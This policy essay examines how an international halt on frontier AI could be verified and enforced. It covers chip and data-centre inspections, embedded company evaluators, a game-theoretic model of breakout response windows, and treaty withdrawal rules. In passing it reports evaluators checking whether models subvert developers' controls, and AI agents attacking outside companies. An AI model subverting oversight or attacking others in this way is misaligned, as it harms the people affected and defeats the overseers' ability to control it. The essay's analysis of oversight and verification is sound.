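In 1992, North Korea told nuclear inspectors that it had separated a small amount of plutonium once. Chemical analysis of their samples suggested that it had done so several times. When the inspectors asked to see two suspected waste sites, North Korea refused, and in March 1993 it announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Other governments could tell from the discrepancy that something was wrong, though not how much plutonium North Korea had.

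AI inspectors will rarely get such help, because a finished computation leaves no residue in a chip. A later visit may find nothing unless somebody recorded what the chip was doing at the time, so the records in the previous step have to be continuous.

Visits can still find undeclared chips, documents and people. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows any member to demand a short-notice inspection anywhere in another member state, which has no right to refuse. No member has used this power. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) suggests international search warrants, approved by a judge whom the host country has accepted, to guard against both weak enforcement by the host and abuse by other countries. Baker and colleagues add that an agreement could define refusing an inspection as a violation, so that inspectors don't have to prove what the site contained.

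### How ready the methods are

Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification: features inside the chips, network taps, sensors such as power meters, whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence. Each layer could eventually verify compliance by itself, and together they would catch violations that a single layer might miss. If three independent layers each had a 40% chance of catching a violation, at least one would catch it 78% of the time.

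The RAND and MIRI papers broadly agree on which verification methods already exist, but differ on how soon the others could be ready and on how well methods that rely on people work.

| Method | Scher and Thiergart (November 2024) | Baker and colleagues (July 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Likely to be effective, with strong precedent | Simple and precedented, whistleblowing ready to use, effectiveness unclear |
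| Secure devices attached to chips | One FlexHEG design testable in under two years, then fitted to existing chips | Some versions fit existing chips, the strongest need redesigned hardware; no date |
| Re-running jobs and checking power use | Needs a data centre both sides trust | Needs trusted clusters and new sensors; technical problems unsolved |
| Features inside chips | Probably need new or better-protected chips | Most transparent in the end, but existing insecure chips may need replacing |

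Scher and Thiergart say most methods in their report need years of research before they can be used. Baker and colleagues expect that others could circumvent the devices in and around chips until that research has made substantial progress. Baker and colleagues' paper had not yet been peer reviewed, and both reports rely more on judgement than on trials. The "under two years" estimate was made two years ago, and researchers were still proposing designs for monitoring clusters in June 2026.

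If governments signed a halt in the next few months, they would have to rely mostly on people rather than technology to check compliance. Scher and Thiergart remain hopeful because giving inspectors more access can often make up for missing technology. An inspector who can walk through a data centre at any hour needs fewer monitoring devices, but also sees much more of what the owner would like to keep private.

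### Checking research

Inspectors who could account for every large cluster would still miss much of the work on better algorithms. Scher cites an analysis which found that about half the innovations behind two recent models, Meta's Llama 3 and China's DeepSeek-V3, had taken fewer than eight H100s, or around 10²¹ FLOP, to develop. Eight H100s can do that much computation in about a day and a half. MIRI's draft would leave groups of up to 16 H100s outside monitored buildings and require no approval below 10²² FLOP, so a researcher could have done this work without telling anyone. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size.

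The draft would restrict the research itself. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of capability falls to a third each year. At that rate, in two and a half years one H100 chip could do what 16 can do now, and inspectors would have to monitor ever smaller machines, eventually including home computers. Progress can also come in jumps, as when the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing needed by a factor of about seven, equivalent to nearly two years of ordinary progress. The draft would restrict a relatively small group of researchers partly to avoid surveillance of everybody else.

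Scher lists 28 ways to check such restrictions, most of them directed at people and organisations. Governments could pay whistleblowers, as the US Securities and Exchange Commission does with 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects, and offer asylum to their families. Inspectors could interview researchers, as inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention may already interview staff. Companies known to have the relevant skills would accept resident auditors, software that scans their code for forbidden experiments, and review of papers before publication. Several employees from different divisions might have to regularly sign statements that no banned work was under way. Scher also includes lie detectors, but notes that scientists have not established their reliability.

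These checks are more practical because probably only some tens of thousands of people can contribute much to frontier research. Ideas that work in small experiments also often fail in large ones, so researchers eventually need enough chips for inspectors to notice. Scher guesses that criminal penalties would reduce effort on frontier research to between 1% and 10% of its former level. If progress fell in proportion, a year's improvement in algorithms would take 10 to 100 years. He calls his estimate speculative, and the people who kept working might well be the best funded, in a secret government project. AI systems may also do most of the research by the time an agreement takes effect. They are easy to copy and harder to find than people, although monitoring them raises fewer legal and moral objections.

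Scientific freedom would suffer heavily. Researchers could face prison for experiments that are ordinary graduate work today, others would read their drafts and monitor their work computers, and foreign inspectors could question them. American law has a precedent in its treatment of nuclear weapon designs, which count as secret no matter how someone arrives at them. In 1979 a court stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb that its author had compiled from open sources. The government dropped the case about six months later, after another publication printed similar material.

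Machine learning is a far larger civilian field than bomb design, and the same mathematics is also used in medicine, translation and research on AI safety. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that restricting research is "controversial and normally a bad idea", and would exempt narrow applications such as self-driving cars. But they deliberately leave open which research a treaty would ban. Until someone defines the banned research, nobody can say how many scientists a ban would affect or whether inspectors could recognise a violation.

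### Evaluators inside companies

The United States has kept full-time inspectors at its nuclear power plants since 1978. AI companies have begun something similar, but voluntarily and with evaluators they choose themselves. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to give outside evaluators access like an employee's. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) said that these evaluators could observe models during training, talk directly to staff and check whether the company was keeping its safety commitments. It also said that nobody had yet set standards for what evaluators should see, how they should report or who should pay them. Anthropic and Accenture, a consulting company, each expected to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years.

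Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 15, 2026) that the outside evaluator METR had started work. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, six METR employees had company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They could not see customer data, legally privileged documents or the architecture of the models. Anthropic could require narrow redactions but could not veto METR's findings, and METR could publicly question a redaction. Other evaluators had fewer rights. SecureBio, a nonprofit reviewing the company's chapter on chemical and biological weapons, needed approval to publish.

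Two reviews of Anthropic's August risk report show how access affects an outside review. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked under older terms. They saw only the company's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have blocked publication, though it made no redactions. For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators also had extensive private data. They agreed with Anthropic that its models as of July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought those models might plausibly have crossed the company's own early warning threshold. If crossing such a threshold triggered a halt, the parties would need this kind of second opinion.

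OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on November 16. METR is to look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run and, under a preliminary agreement, test the company's monitoring. Apollo Research, which studies deceptive AI, is sending six people for four months to investigate whether models try to subvert their developers' controls. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's alignment tests. Goodfire, which analyses the internal workings of models, will monitor training runs mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

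These terms are narrower than the September promise. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI can in many cases approve the members of an assessment team and choose which staff they interview. (The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI.) Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) praises the choice of assessors but quotes a term that bars Apollo Research from publishing what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo may still say that OpenAI declined to confirm something. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats this right to explain the limits of its work as essential.

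Evaluators like these could verify some parts of a halt. If Anthropic let METR see its plans and computing records, METR could confirm that the company had scheduled its next pretraining run for November and had not started it early. To hide a large run, staff would have to deceive colleagues in the same office, which is harder than misleading the public. But the assessments announced at OpenAI concern how models behave and whether safeguards work, not whether the company is keeping to a halt.

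An evaluator with complete access to one company still could not tell what its rivals or a government laboratory were doing. Evaluators who leave after six weeks or four months cannot vouch for what happens afterwards. They may also be unable to publish the numbers another party wants, since Anthropic names computing and training information as commercially sensitive. They cannot read everything themselves either. When METR and a colleague from another group investigated the Hugging Face attack, they had six days on site and delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered much worse than a human researcher's.

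An evaluator chosen by the company would also satisfy few foreign governments. Amodei has made embedded evaluators one of his five principles for American legislation, and such a law could take the choice away from companies. For a halt between the United States and China, the evaluators would probably have to answer to a body that both governments control.

### When proof exposes secrets

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that the difficulty of inspection often keeps states arming when an agreement would be cheaper for both. Inspections have to reveal enough to prove compliance, but not so much that they endanger the inspected state, and sometimes no level of openness meets both conditions. Coe and Vaynman found this problem in Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, in the arms competition between the world wars and in the Cold War.

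Iraq shows that the fear can be reasonable. In the 1990s, UN inspectors searched the country for banned weapons, and American intelligence used the inspections to listen in on the services that protected Saddam Hussein. When American and British aircraft bombed Iraq in December 1998, those services were among the targets.

The payoffs of the lower-danger case show when a deal fails for this reason. In that case, two parties each gain 3 units by stopping together instead of racing, and cheating stops being worthwhile once the chance of detection times the penalty exceeds 2. Suppose that complete openness would certainly expose any cheating but would make each party lose 5 units through exposed secrets, and that both effects grow in proportion to openness. With a penalty of 5, the parties need slightly more than 40% openness. Each then loses about 2 units and still gains about 1 overall. With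 a penalty of 2.5, they need slightly more than 80% openness and each loses about 4 units, so both would rather race. If a device gave inspectors the same chance of detection while exposing only a quarter as much, the loss would fall to about 1 unit and both would prefer the deal to racing.

Inspections can expose more in AI than in arms control in some ways. Someone with access to a data centre's computers might copy a model worth billions, whereas knowing a missile's location doesn't let an inspector take it. The same chips may also serve hospitals and military planners on the same day, so an inspector who monitors their use closely enough to rule out training could learn about both.

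The remedies are meant to give inspectors a result without showing them the sensitive information behind it. Baker and colleagues want devices that analyse sensitive data confidentially and report only whether a job complied. From 1996 to 2002, the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency developed similar equipment to measure plutonium from weapons and show only whether it passed, but they never put it into use. Both sides would have to examine such a device thoroughly, because it could reveal the inspected side's secrets or give the inspector a false result.

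Simpler precautions are available sooner. Baker and colleagues would limit verification to projects that use thousands of chips for months. This would protect the privacy of most companies and universities, but it would not be enough to verify a limit as low as MIRI's. Baker and colleagues would also require several parties to approve any action by a device that can shut chips down, so that no single government could use it as a weapon. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a host country may cover sensitive equipment and switch off computer screens during a challenge inspection, as long as it makes every reasonable effort to address the inspectors' concern in another way.

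Governments could develop and test these arrangements before agreeing to stop anything. In August 2026 the Institute for Progress recommended that the United States use its AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures, and that countries with national AI institutes build the technical capacity together. American and Chinese engineers could start by trying to break the same monitoring device, installed on chips that hold nothing secret.

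## What deters a breach, and how long a halt can hold

Inspectors can report a breach, but a report alone does not deter one. A party may also sign in good faith and later find that it would gain by breaking its word. Political scientists call this a *commitment problem*, and Robert Powell argued in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) that it explains many wars. Suppose two states share 10 units equally, and one is growing so fast that in two years it could take 7 by force. It can promise now to take only 5, but nobody could hold it to that promise later. Its rival may therefore do better to fight now, even if neither state has misjudged the other.

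The balance can shift less visibly during an AI halt. If companies keep buying chips to serve customers and researchers keep finding better methods, a secret programme that would have taken a year when the parties signed might later take only months.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *The Coalition* (2025) compares a halt to wartime alliances between rivals and acknowledges that such coalitions last only as long as the threat. China's Nationalists and Communists suspended their civil war to fight Japan but had resumed it by 1946. A halt might be even harder to sustain, because if it worked, governments would never see the danger it prevented but would still see their rivals.

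### How a follower catches up

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, estimates how quickly such a shift could undermine a halt. The paper is about the *response window*, the time a party has to act on a rival's breakout before the breakout becomes decisive. In its main example, a leading country and a follower six months behind agree to stop advancing their models for 36 months, while both continue safety research. If the follower secretly resumes, its progress each month is

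dB/dt = a × e^(γt) × φ(B)/φ(0) + δ × (L − B)

where B is the follower's capability and L is the leader's.

The first term is the follower's own research. It starts at speed a, grows at rate γ as the country adds computing power, and speeds up as better models help with research, an effect represented by φ. The second term is *diffusion*, which is what the follower learns from the leader's work. Diffusion closes a fixed share δ of the remaining gap each month, so it slows to nothing as the follower catches up.

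A simplified version of the arithmetic holds the follower's own research speed constant. Measure the gap in months of the follower's present progress, so that it starts at 6, and suppose 0.8 of each month's progress comes from the leader and 0.2 from the follower's own work. Diffusion then closes 0.8/6, or about 13%, of the gap each month. Once the leader stops, the gap is still about 1.9 after six months, and the follower takes another six to close the rest. In general, the catch-up time from a gap G is

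T = (1/δ) × ln(1 + δG/a)

which here is 7.5 × ln 5, or about 12 months. A halted leader thus stays ahead for about twice as long as its six-month lead suggests.

Gan took the six-month lag and the 12-month catch-up time from the AI Futures Project's work and did not measure either himself. He calculated that, if both numbers are right, about 81% of the follower's progress initially comes from diffusion.

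The full model also assumes that computing power doubles every six months, and that a country needs four times as much to do research twice as fast. The follower's research capacity therefore doubles every year of the pause, even though its models stay the same. If it cheats on the first day, it needs 12 months to reach the leader's frozen level. If it waits a year, it needs 8.61 months, and if it waits two years, 5.74. The gap between the two countries' models is the same in all three cases, so a government that watched only the models would not notice that it had less time to respond.

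### The price of deterrence

In the model, each country gets 2.5 units if both pause and 1.0 if both race. If only one advances and its rival doesn't respond, it gets 3.2 and the rival gets 0.6. This is a prisoner's dilemma, like the lower-danger case for Alder and Birch. Gan derives the payoffs by valuing survival at 1 and full control of AI at 4. The two countries split the value of control equally on average, unless one advances and the other doesn't respond. He sets the chance of catastrophe at 10% if neither advances, 20% if one does and 40% if both do. He then subtracts 0.8 units for developing AI or 0.2 for pausing.

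If inspectors discover a breakout within the response window, the other country restarts and the cheat gets 1.0 instead of 3.2. With probability p of timely discovery, cheating is therefore worth 3.2 − 2.2p, which falls to 2.5 (the value of honesty) when p is about 32%. If inspectors make discoveries at an average rate of m per month and the window lasts w months, then

p = 1 − e^(−mw)

and a 32% chance requires m × w to be at least 0.383. Halving the window therefore doubles the monitoring needed.

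Monitoring reduces each country's payoff by 27 × m units. Neither country will give up more than the 1.5 units it gains from pausing together instead of racing. This limits m to about 0.0556, so the window has to be at least 0.383/0.0556, or 6.89 months.

| Month of the pause | Follower's catch-up time (months) | Cost of enough monitoring | Value of pausing after that cost | Better than racing (1.0)? |
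|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.86 | 1.64 | Yes |
| 6 | 10.25 | 1.01 | 1.49 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.61 | 1.20 | 1.30 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.10 | 1.46 | 1.04 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.74 | 1.80 | 0.70 | No |

The catch-up time reaches 6.89 months at month 18.9. After that, inspectors could still deter cheating, but both countries would rather race than pay for the inspections. Even before then, the agreement doesn't guarantee cooperation, because both countries still do better by racing if each expects the other to advance.

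Monitoring that is just enough to deter cheating would still let a country that cheated anyway succeed 68% of the time. A 90% chance of catching a breakout in time would cost each country about 5.2 units even at the start of the pause, more than three times what it gains from the agreement. Governments would therefore have to trust their rival to act in its own interest, because enough monitoring to be confident of catching it would cost more than the agreement is worth.

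### What moves the date

| Change to the main example | Last month in which the halt is worth its cost |
|---|---|
| No change | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never worth it |
| The follower matches the leader's safety research | 25.5 |
| Restarting takes two months after a discovery | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
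| The leader would win 55% of control in a race | 10.8 |
| The follower has as much computing power as the leader and gets nothing by diffusion | Never worth it |

When monitoring costs half as much, cooperation doesn't fail at month 31.8. The game no longer applies by then, because the 36-month pause would end before a cheat could catch up.

Matched safety research helps because it makes pausing together more valuable without helping a country that cheats. In a simulation, it reduces the risk of catastrophe by about a third over a 36-month pause. Gan applies the same reduction to the assumed 10% risk, which lowers it to 6.8%. Pausing together is then worth 2.6 units, and the countries can accept a response window of 5.44 months. Inspectors would have to confirm that the research was taking place, and the benefit remains as long as this adds less than 27% to the cost of monitoring.

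The closer two rival countries are in capability, the less time they have to respond to a breach. If they are exactly level, a secret advance puts the cheat ahead at once, so whether the halt holds depends on how large a lead would be decisive. If six months of full-speed progress were enough, the halt would never be worthwhile. If it took twelve months, cooperation could last until month 12.4. American estimates of the lead over China range from about six months to two years, so negotiators would first have to agree on whether the two countries were level.

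### What the dates rest on

Gan presents the dates as results of the chosen inputs, not forecasts of how long a treaty would last. The dates depend heavily on the payoffs, and no evidence supports the values given to survival and control. The assumed risks are also lower than those in the development scenario that supplies the rest of the model. In that scenario, racing carries an 80% chance of catastrophe, so the leader would at first rather let a cheat win than race. Its threat to restart becomes believable only after 6.1 months, when safety research has made racing more survivable, and the pause is then worthwhile only until month 10.4. With a much lower estimate of the danger, the threat is believable from the start, but the countries gain so little from pausing that the agreement is worthwhile only until month 0.1.

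The model also assumes that being overtaken is decisive, which may be wrong. If the follower cheated from the first day and the leader stayed halted without responding for 36 months, the follower would overtake it. But the leader would restart with far more computing power, and its AI would still be the first to surpass the best human experts, in month 39.6. Overtaking the leader is therefore decisive only if the follower can use a temporary lead to do lasting damage, for example by disabling the leader's data centres.

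Gan calculates how long the leader has to respond to a breakout by the follower, but assumes that the follower always has 12 months to respond to one by the leader. The leader also accumulates chips, so if it would need 12 months of full-speed progress for a decisive breakout at the start, it would need less later. Cooperation would then end at month 12.4 instead of 18.9.

The cost of monitoring also excludes the harm from secrets that inspections might expose, which Coe and Vaynman blame for the rarity of arms control. Suppose such exposure did 0.3 units of harm to each country, however intense the monitoring was. Each would then spend at most 1.2 units on inspections, and the halt would stop being worthwhile at about month 12. If the harm exceeded about 0.64 units, the countries would never start the halt.

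The benefit of a halt is also uncertain. In the simulation, a 24-month pause cuts the chance of catastrophe from 80% to about 7% if the first country to finish developing its AI can end the danger from the other's. If it cannot, the pause cuts the chance only from 99% to 79%.

The response window shrinks as usable computing power grows. This is the most reliable result because it does not depend on the payoffs. The exact month is much less useful to negotiators. They would do better to regularly re-estimate the catch-up time and tighten inspections as it falls. A ten-month deadline for finding a breach would be short enough on the first day of the example but too long a year later.

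### What a cap on new chips would change

If growing computing power shortens the window, the parties could stop that growth. Gan's equation would then give a catch-up time of about 15 months throughout the pause, so the monitoring needed would not rise. Even slowing growth, so that computing power doubled every year instead of every six months, would keep the halt worthwhile until about month 42, provided the pause lasted long enough.

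But a cap on chips would achieve much less if methods kept improving. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed for a given capability falls to a third of its previous level each year. At that rate, the effective power of a fixed stock of chips would double about every seven and a half months, so the window would shrink almost as fast as before.

Scher and colleagues' draft agreement has the opposite gap. It would ban research into more efficient training and better chips but let factories keep making existing designs. They also considered removing existing chips and the industry that makes them. A country might then need a decade or more to rebuild what it needed for a breakout, and others would almost certainly notice. Scher and colleagues decided that the extra warning was not clearly worth losing so many useful chips, because they expect inspectors to be able to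 monitor the chips.

As a middle course, the parties could let owners replace broken chips but not add to the total. Existing services could continue but not grow much, and chipmakers would lose most of their orders. If a complete stop to growth was too expensive, the parties could choose a slower rate instead. Either cap would have to take effect early, because it would preserve what remained of the response window but could not restore what the parties had already lost.

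### Whether a five-year pause could hold

The AI Futures Project's Plan A includes a five-year pause, but in Gan's main example, cooperation would fail less than a third of the way through. Halving the cost of monitoring would extend cooperation to about month 36. For cooperation to last almost to the end, monitoring would have to cost about a sixth of what the example assumes. By that point, a secret programme could catch up in about five weeks, so the other country would have only that long to find the programme, confirm what it had found, and restart.

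Two features of Plan A could make the window even shorter. The United States and China would advance together before the pause, so they would probably be close to equal when it began. They would also pause development when AI reached about the level of the best human experts. In the model, AI at that level speeds up research ten times as much as AI at the level where the example's pause begins.

On the other hand, a country that cheats in the model can secretly use its entire AI programme, while under Plan A it would have only the 1.5% or so of its chips that inspectors had missed. Because research speed in the model rises with the square root of computing power, those chips would give the country about 12% of its normal research speed. It could instead take over all its declared chips, but the auditors would probably notice within days.

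The 18.9-month limit therefore applies better to a halt in which each country keeps control of its own chips. A five-year pause might hold if auditors controlled nearly all the chips and new ones went only to audited sites. Under a weaker agreement, the parties would do better to plan a halt of about a year and renew it only after checking how much warning they still had.

### How the parties could respond to a breach

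The draft by Scher and colleagues starts with consultation, with short deadlines for the accused state to acknowledge and answer a complaint. The coalition's governing council could then call for an inspection, and the state would have 24 hours to open the site. But the council would have to agree by consensus, so either the United States or China could block an inspection of its own sites. Both countries would still collect their own intelligence, and the draft lets any member act on credible evidence.

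If the council found a violation, it could demand closer monitoring, make the violator give up AI hardware, or call for sanctions. Sanctions would usually be too slow to stop a breakout that took months. The UN Security Council first imposed them on Iran over its nuclear programme in December 2006, and almost seven years passed before Iran accepted the interim deal of November 2013. Sanctions might still deter a government that cared about its long-run trade.

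Withholding chips could work faster. Scher and colleagues describe three methods but left them out of their draft. The United States and China could install switches that let each permanently shut down the other's large clusters. New chips could need regular approval from several countries to keep running. The parties could also put important data centres in third countries, which could seize them after a breach. Requiring regular approval looks like the best of these, because it works without an attack and the parties can restore approval after a mistake. With permanent switches, either country could cripple the other's economy, and so could any hacker who broke into the system.

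The parties could also respond by resuming development, which is the only punishment in Gan's model. This deters a breach only if the injured country would rather race than wait once a breach has happened. In the main example, it would restart because it would recover strategic value worth 1.2 units and lose 0.8 to spending and extra danger. But a government that thought a race would probably end in catastrophe might not restart, and such a government has the strongest reason to want a halt. A limited response may be easier to believe, such as a right to train models only up to the level the cheat has reached.

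The draft authorises "Protective Actions" as a last resort, including cyber sabotage, seizure of chips and military strikes on data centres. A state that used them would have to say publicly what it was targeting and what would make it stop. It could not annex territory or try to change a government, and the council would review its action afterwards. The other members would promise not to retaliate. Scher and colleagues spell out these rules because they think the threat deters better when everyone knows them.

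The Machine Intelligence Research Institute gives a more basic reason for including force. Some governments or companies may believe that superintelligence would bring them unlimited wealth and power, and nobody can deter anyone who expects to gain that much. The coalition would then have to make a breakout physically impossible. This is a good argument for controlling chips before a crisis but a weaker one for relying on bombs, because a coalition that had let a determined state build up a large supply of chips would already have lost its safest chance to act.

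### Escalation and mistakes

Some strategists think the threat of sabotage could restrain AI development even without an agreement. Barnett and Scher think this would require each country's security to fall within a narrow range, strong enough to keep out terrorists but weak enough for rival governments to see its progress and disrupt it. They rate the risk of war in such a world as high, because nobody knows whether the arrangement would be stable or how a country would react to sabotage.

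Critics also doubt that governments would see the danger in time to threaten a racing rival. AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* argues in response that security officials would understand the stakes, and that even a country's allies would be alarmed if it let AI systems design their successors with little human oversight. But officials may understand the danger and still fail to persuade their leaders. In autumn 2026, the American president promised not to slow AI development, even though AI agents had attacked outside companies that summer.

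False alarms are another danger, and Gan's model leaves them out by assuming that inspectors' discoveries are always correct. Suppose there is a 2% chance in any three months that a rival is cheating, and that inspectors raise the alarm 80% of the time when the rival is cheating and 5% of the time when it is not. Only about a quarter of alarms would be real. If a second, independent check with the same accuracy also raised the alarm, the chance that the rival was cheating would rise to about 84%. Waiting for a second check is wise, but it uses up part of the response window.

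Governments have mistakenly gone to war over suspected weapons, with better evidence than they might have about AI. The United States and Britain invaded Iraq in March 2003 to remove weapons of mass destruction, although UN inspectors had been back in Iraq for almost four months and had found none. After the war, an American-led search found no stockpiles.

An attack can also strengthen the programme it is meant to stop. Israel destroyed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, and the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer found in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) that the attack led Iraq to begin a determined and secret effort to build a bomb. A government whose data centre had been bombed might hide its next one, or let its developers take more risks to finish sooner.

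The threat of force is least believable between the United States and China, the two countries that matter most. Both have nuclear weapons, and neither could be sure that a strike on a data centre would stay limited. A promise not to retaliate would be unreliable once missiles had been launched. A licence that lapses or a limited resumption of training is a more believable threat between them, and both leave time to correct an error.

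### States that never signed

A treaty cannot take away the rights of a state that has not joined it. The draft treaty would still let members act against outsiders, because superintelligence built anywhere would endanger everyone. It cites the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, but that article refers to an armed attack, and a training run is not one. Members could promise not to punish one another for a strike on an outsider, but the outsider would have made no such promise and might have powerful allies.

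Members would treat a state that left the agreement in much the same way. The state would have to give 12 months' notice and hand over or disable its large clusters and chipmaking equipment during that time. If it later tried to build superintelligence, members could still use force. Scher and colleagues note that the UN imposed sanctions on North Korea after its 2006 nuclear test, although it had already left the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The long notice period is risky because a follower in Gan's example could catch up in 12 months or less. Members would need control of the chips soon after receiving the notice.

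An outsider can shorten a halt without cheating, because it never agreed to stop. If it were six months behind and had the follower's resources, it would overtake the members in about a year, however well they inspected one another. Gan finds that cutting its own research speed by a quarter would lengthen its catch-up time from 12 months to 13.5, while halving the rate at which it learns from the leaders would lengthen it to 14.9. Most states have far fewer chips than this follower and would have to rely on what they could copy. Members could start to slow that learning without threatening anyone, by protecting their own models and research from theft.

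## How a halt is relaxed or ended

A government deciding whether to join a halt will want to know how the halt could end. Suppose, for illustration, that it expects a payoff of 6 from racing, after accounting for the danger, and 5 from a permanent halt, which would limit it to today's AI. It will refuse a permanent halt. But if it sees a probability r that the halt will end with AI that is both safe and more capable, an outcome worth 12, then halting is worth 5 + 7r. That is better than racing if r is above one-seventh.

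An exit can also be too easy. Let e be the chance that a rival leaves early and pulls ahead, which would give the government a payoff of −1. If r is one-half, halting is worth 8.5 − 9.5e, and the government should join only if e is below about 26%. Drafters of other treaties have faced the same tension. *How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement* (2020) reports that scholars have theorised that a withdrawal clause attracts members because it insures them against others leaving or circumstances changing. A long notice period then discourages members from leaving suddenly to gain an advantage.

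### Raising the limit and ending the agreement

In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026), Lennart Finke, a researcher at ETH Zürich, distinguishes two kinds of condition. Meeting a *relaxation condition* loosens the limit and moves the agreement to its next phase, while meeting a *termination condition* ends the agreement permanently. Finke treats termination as a special case of relaxation, because raising a cap on training compute far enough has the same effect as abolishing it. He assumes that the NATO countries and China have signed an agreement with such a cap, that a few weaker outsiders have not, and that no signatory can switch off another's chips.

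He surveyed eight sets of arms control and environmental agreements, including START I, the Paris Agreement and the ozone treaties. None of these agreements includes criteria for ending the whole treaty once it has achieved its purpose. Their exit terms mostly cover a state that wants to leave before then. That makes sense for nuclear weapons, which will stay dangerous for as long as anyone can build them. But most advocates of a halt want it to last only until researchers have solved certain problems, so its drafters will find little to copy in these agreements.

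Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the parties can end any treaty, even one without an exit clause, if they all consent. In rare cases, one party can leave by invoking a fundamental change of circumstances that nobody foresaw. Finke thinks this might apply if an outsider gained a realistic chance of overtaking the members. The argument would be weaker if the drafters had discussed that danger, because the parties could hardly claim not to have foreseen it.

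### Finke's four tests

Finke judges a condition for relaxing a limit by four criteria. The first is *accuracy*: the condition should track whether the risks have really fallen, even though companies will spend heavily to satisfy it and others may try to keep the limit in place. It has *verifiability* if everyone can tell when it has been met, from evidence they all trust. It preserves *sovereignty* if a state can still leave when its view of AI changes. It has *precedent* if similar conditions have worked in earlier treaties.

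He ranks accuracy first, then sovereignty, verifiability and precedent. The ranking assumes that governments fear AI about as much as they feared nuclear war in the 1960s, and that they also expect large economic gains from it.

| Condition | Accuracy | Sovereignty | Verifiability | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| No incidents involving AI | Medium | Medium | High | Low |
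| A single worldwide AI project | Medium | Low | High | Low |
| No relaxation condition | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
| Fixed time limit | Low | Medium | High | High |
| Withdrawal for extraordinary events | Low | High | Low | Medium |
| Conditions left for later | Not graded | High | Not graded | Medium |

"Preparedness" covers safety research and society's readiness for effects such as cyberattacks and job losses. Expert consensus is one way to judge it. Preparedness is the only candidate condition rated high for accuracy, but Finke acknowledges that nobody yet knows how best to measure it, so the rating applies to a condition that still has to be written.

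Some of the other grades look generous. Finke himself doubts that a lack of incidents under a limit would show that development without one was safe, and he notes that someone who wanted to keep the limit could cause incidents on purpose. One database lists 370 AI incidents in 2025, 211 of them attributed to malicious actors. A global project has a different flaw, because a state whose membership was required to end the agreement could keep the limit in force by staying out.

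### His recommendation, and what happens by default

Finke recommends that the agreement run for five years. Early in that period, the parties would create an organisation to propose conditions for relaxing the halt. The conditions would have to cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and catastrophic changes in society, and the parties would have to accept them. If the parties could not agree after five years, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it.

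He borrows the idea from the 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, in which governments promised research and left the binding limits to the Montreal Protocol two years later. Because AI moves much faster than ozone loss, he reverses the order, setting the limit first and the conditions for raising it later. The delay would also let the parties see how safety research progresses under the limit before deciding what to require of it.

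The weak point of Finke's proposal is that the halt would end after five years if the parties agreed on nothing, so a government that wanted to resume would only have to reject both the proposed conditions and the extension. As a variation, Finke suggests that the consent of some signatories could be enough to move to the next phase. The draft by Scher and colleagues instead has no end date, and relaxing its thresholds would take a consensus of the governing council, so any member could keep them in place.

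The Non-Proliferation Treaty used a third arrangement, a conference after 25 years to decide by majority vote whether the treaty would continue indefinitely or for one or more further fixed periods. Delegates could not vote to end it immediately. In May 1995 the conference made the treaty permanent. A halt could use the same procedure, with a vote every two years on how long to continue, though a government that fears being locked in would see the 1995 result as a warning.

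### Withdrawal clauses

Article X of the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)* (UNODA) lets a member leave if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. It must give three months' notice to the other members and the Security Council and describe those events. Nielsen and Simpson (2004) trace the basic clause to the 1963 test ban treaty and say the NPT's drafters added the requirements to notify the Security Council and give reasons. The departing state is still the only judge of whether its reasons are good enough.

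On March 12, 1993, during a dispute with IAEA inspectors, North Korea gave notice that it would withdraw from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). In June it "suspended the effectuation" of its withdrawal, according to the IAEA's *Fact Sheet on DPRK Nuclear Safeguards*. On January 10, 2003, it announced that it was leaving, effective the next day. According to NTI, an American organisation that works on nuclear security, North Korea argued that it did not need to give new notice because it had suspended its withdrawal on the last day of the notice period in 1993. In its statement, published by Atomic Archive as *Text of North Korea's Statement on NPT Withdrawal*, it blamed American hostility and two IAEA resolutions.

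Many governments never accepted that North Korea had left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The dispute made little practical difference, because North Korea tested nuclear weapons in 2006 and 2009 anyway. The International Peace Institute (2010) listed the adequacy of the treaty's withdrawal rules among the main concerns for that year's review conference.

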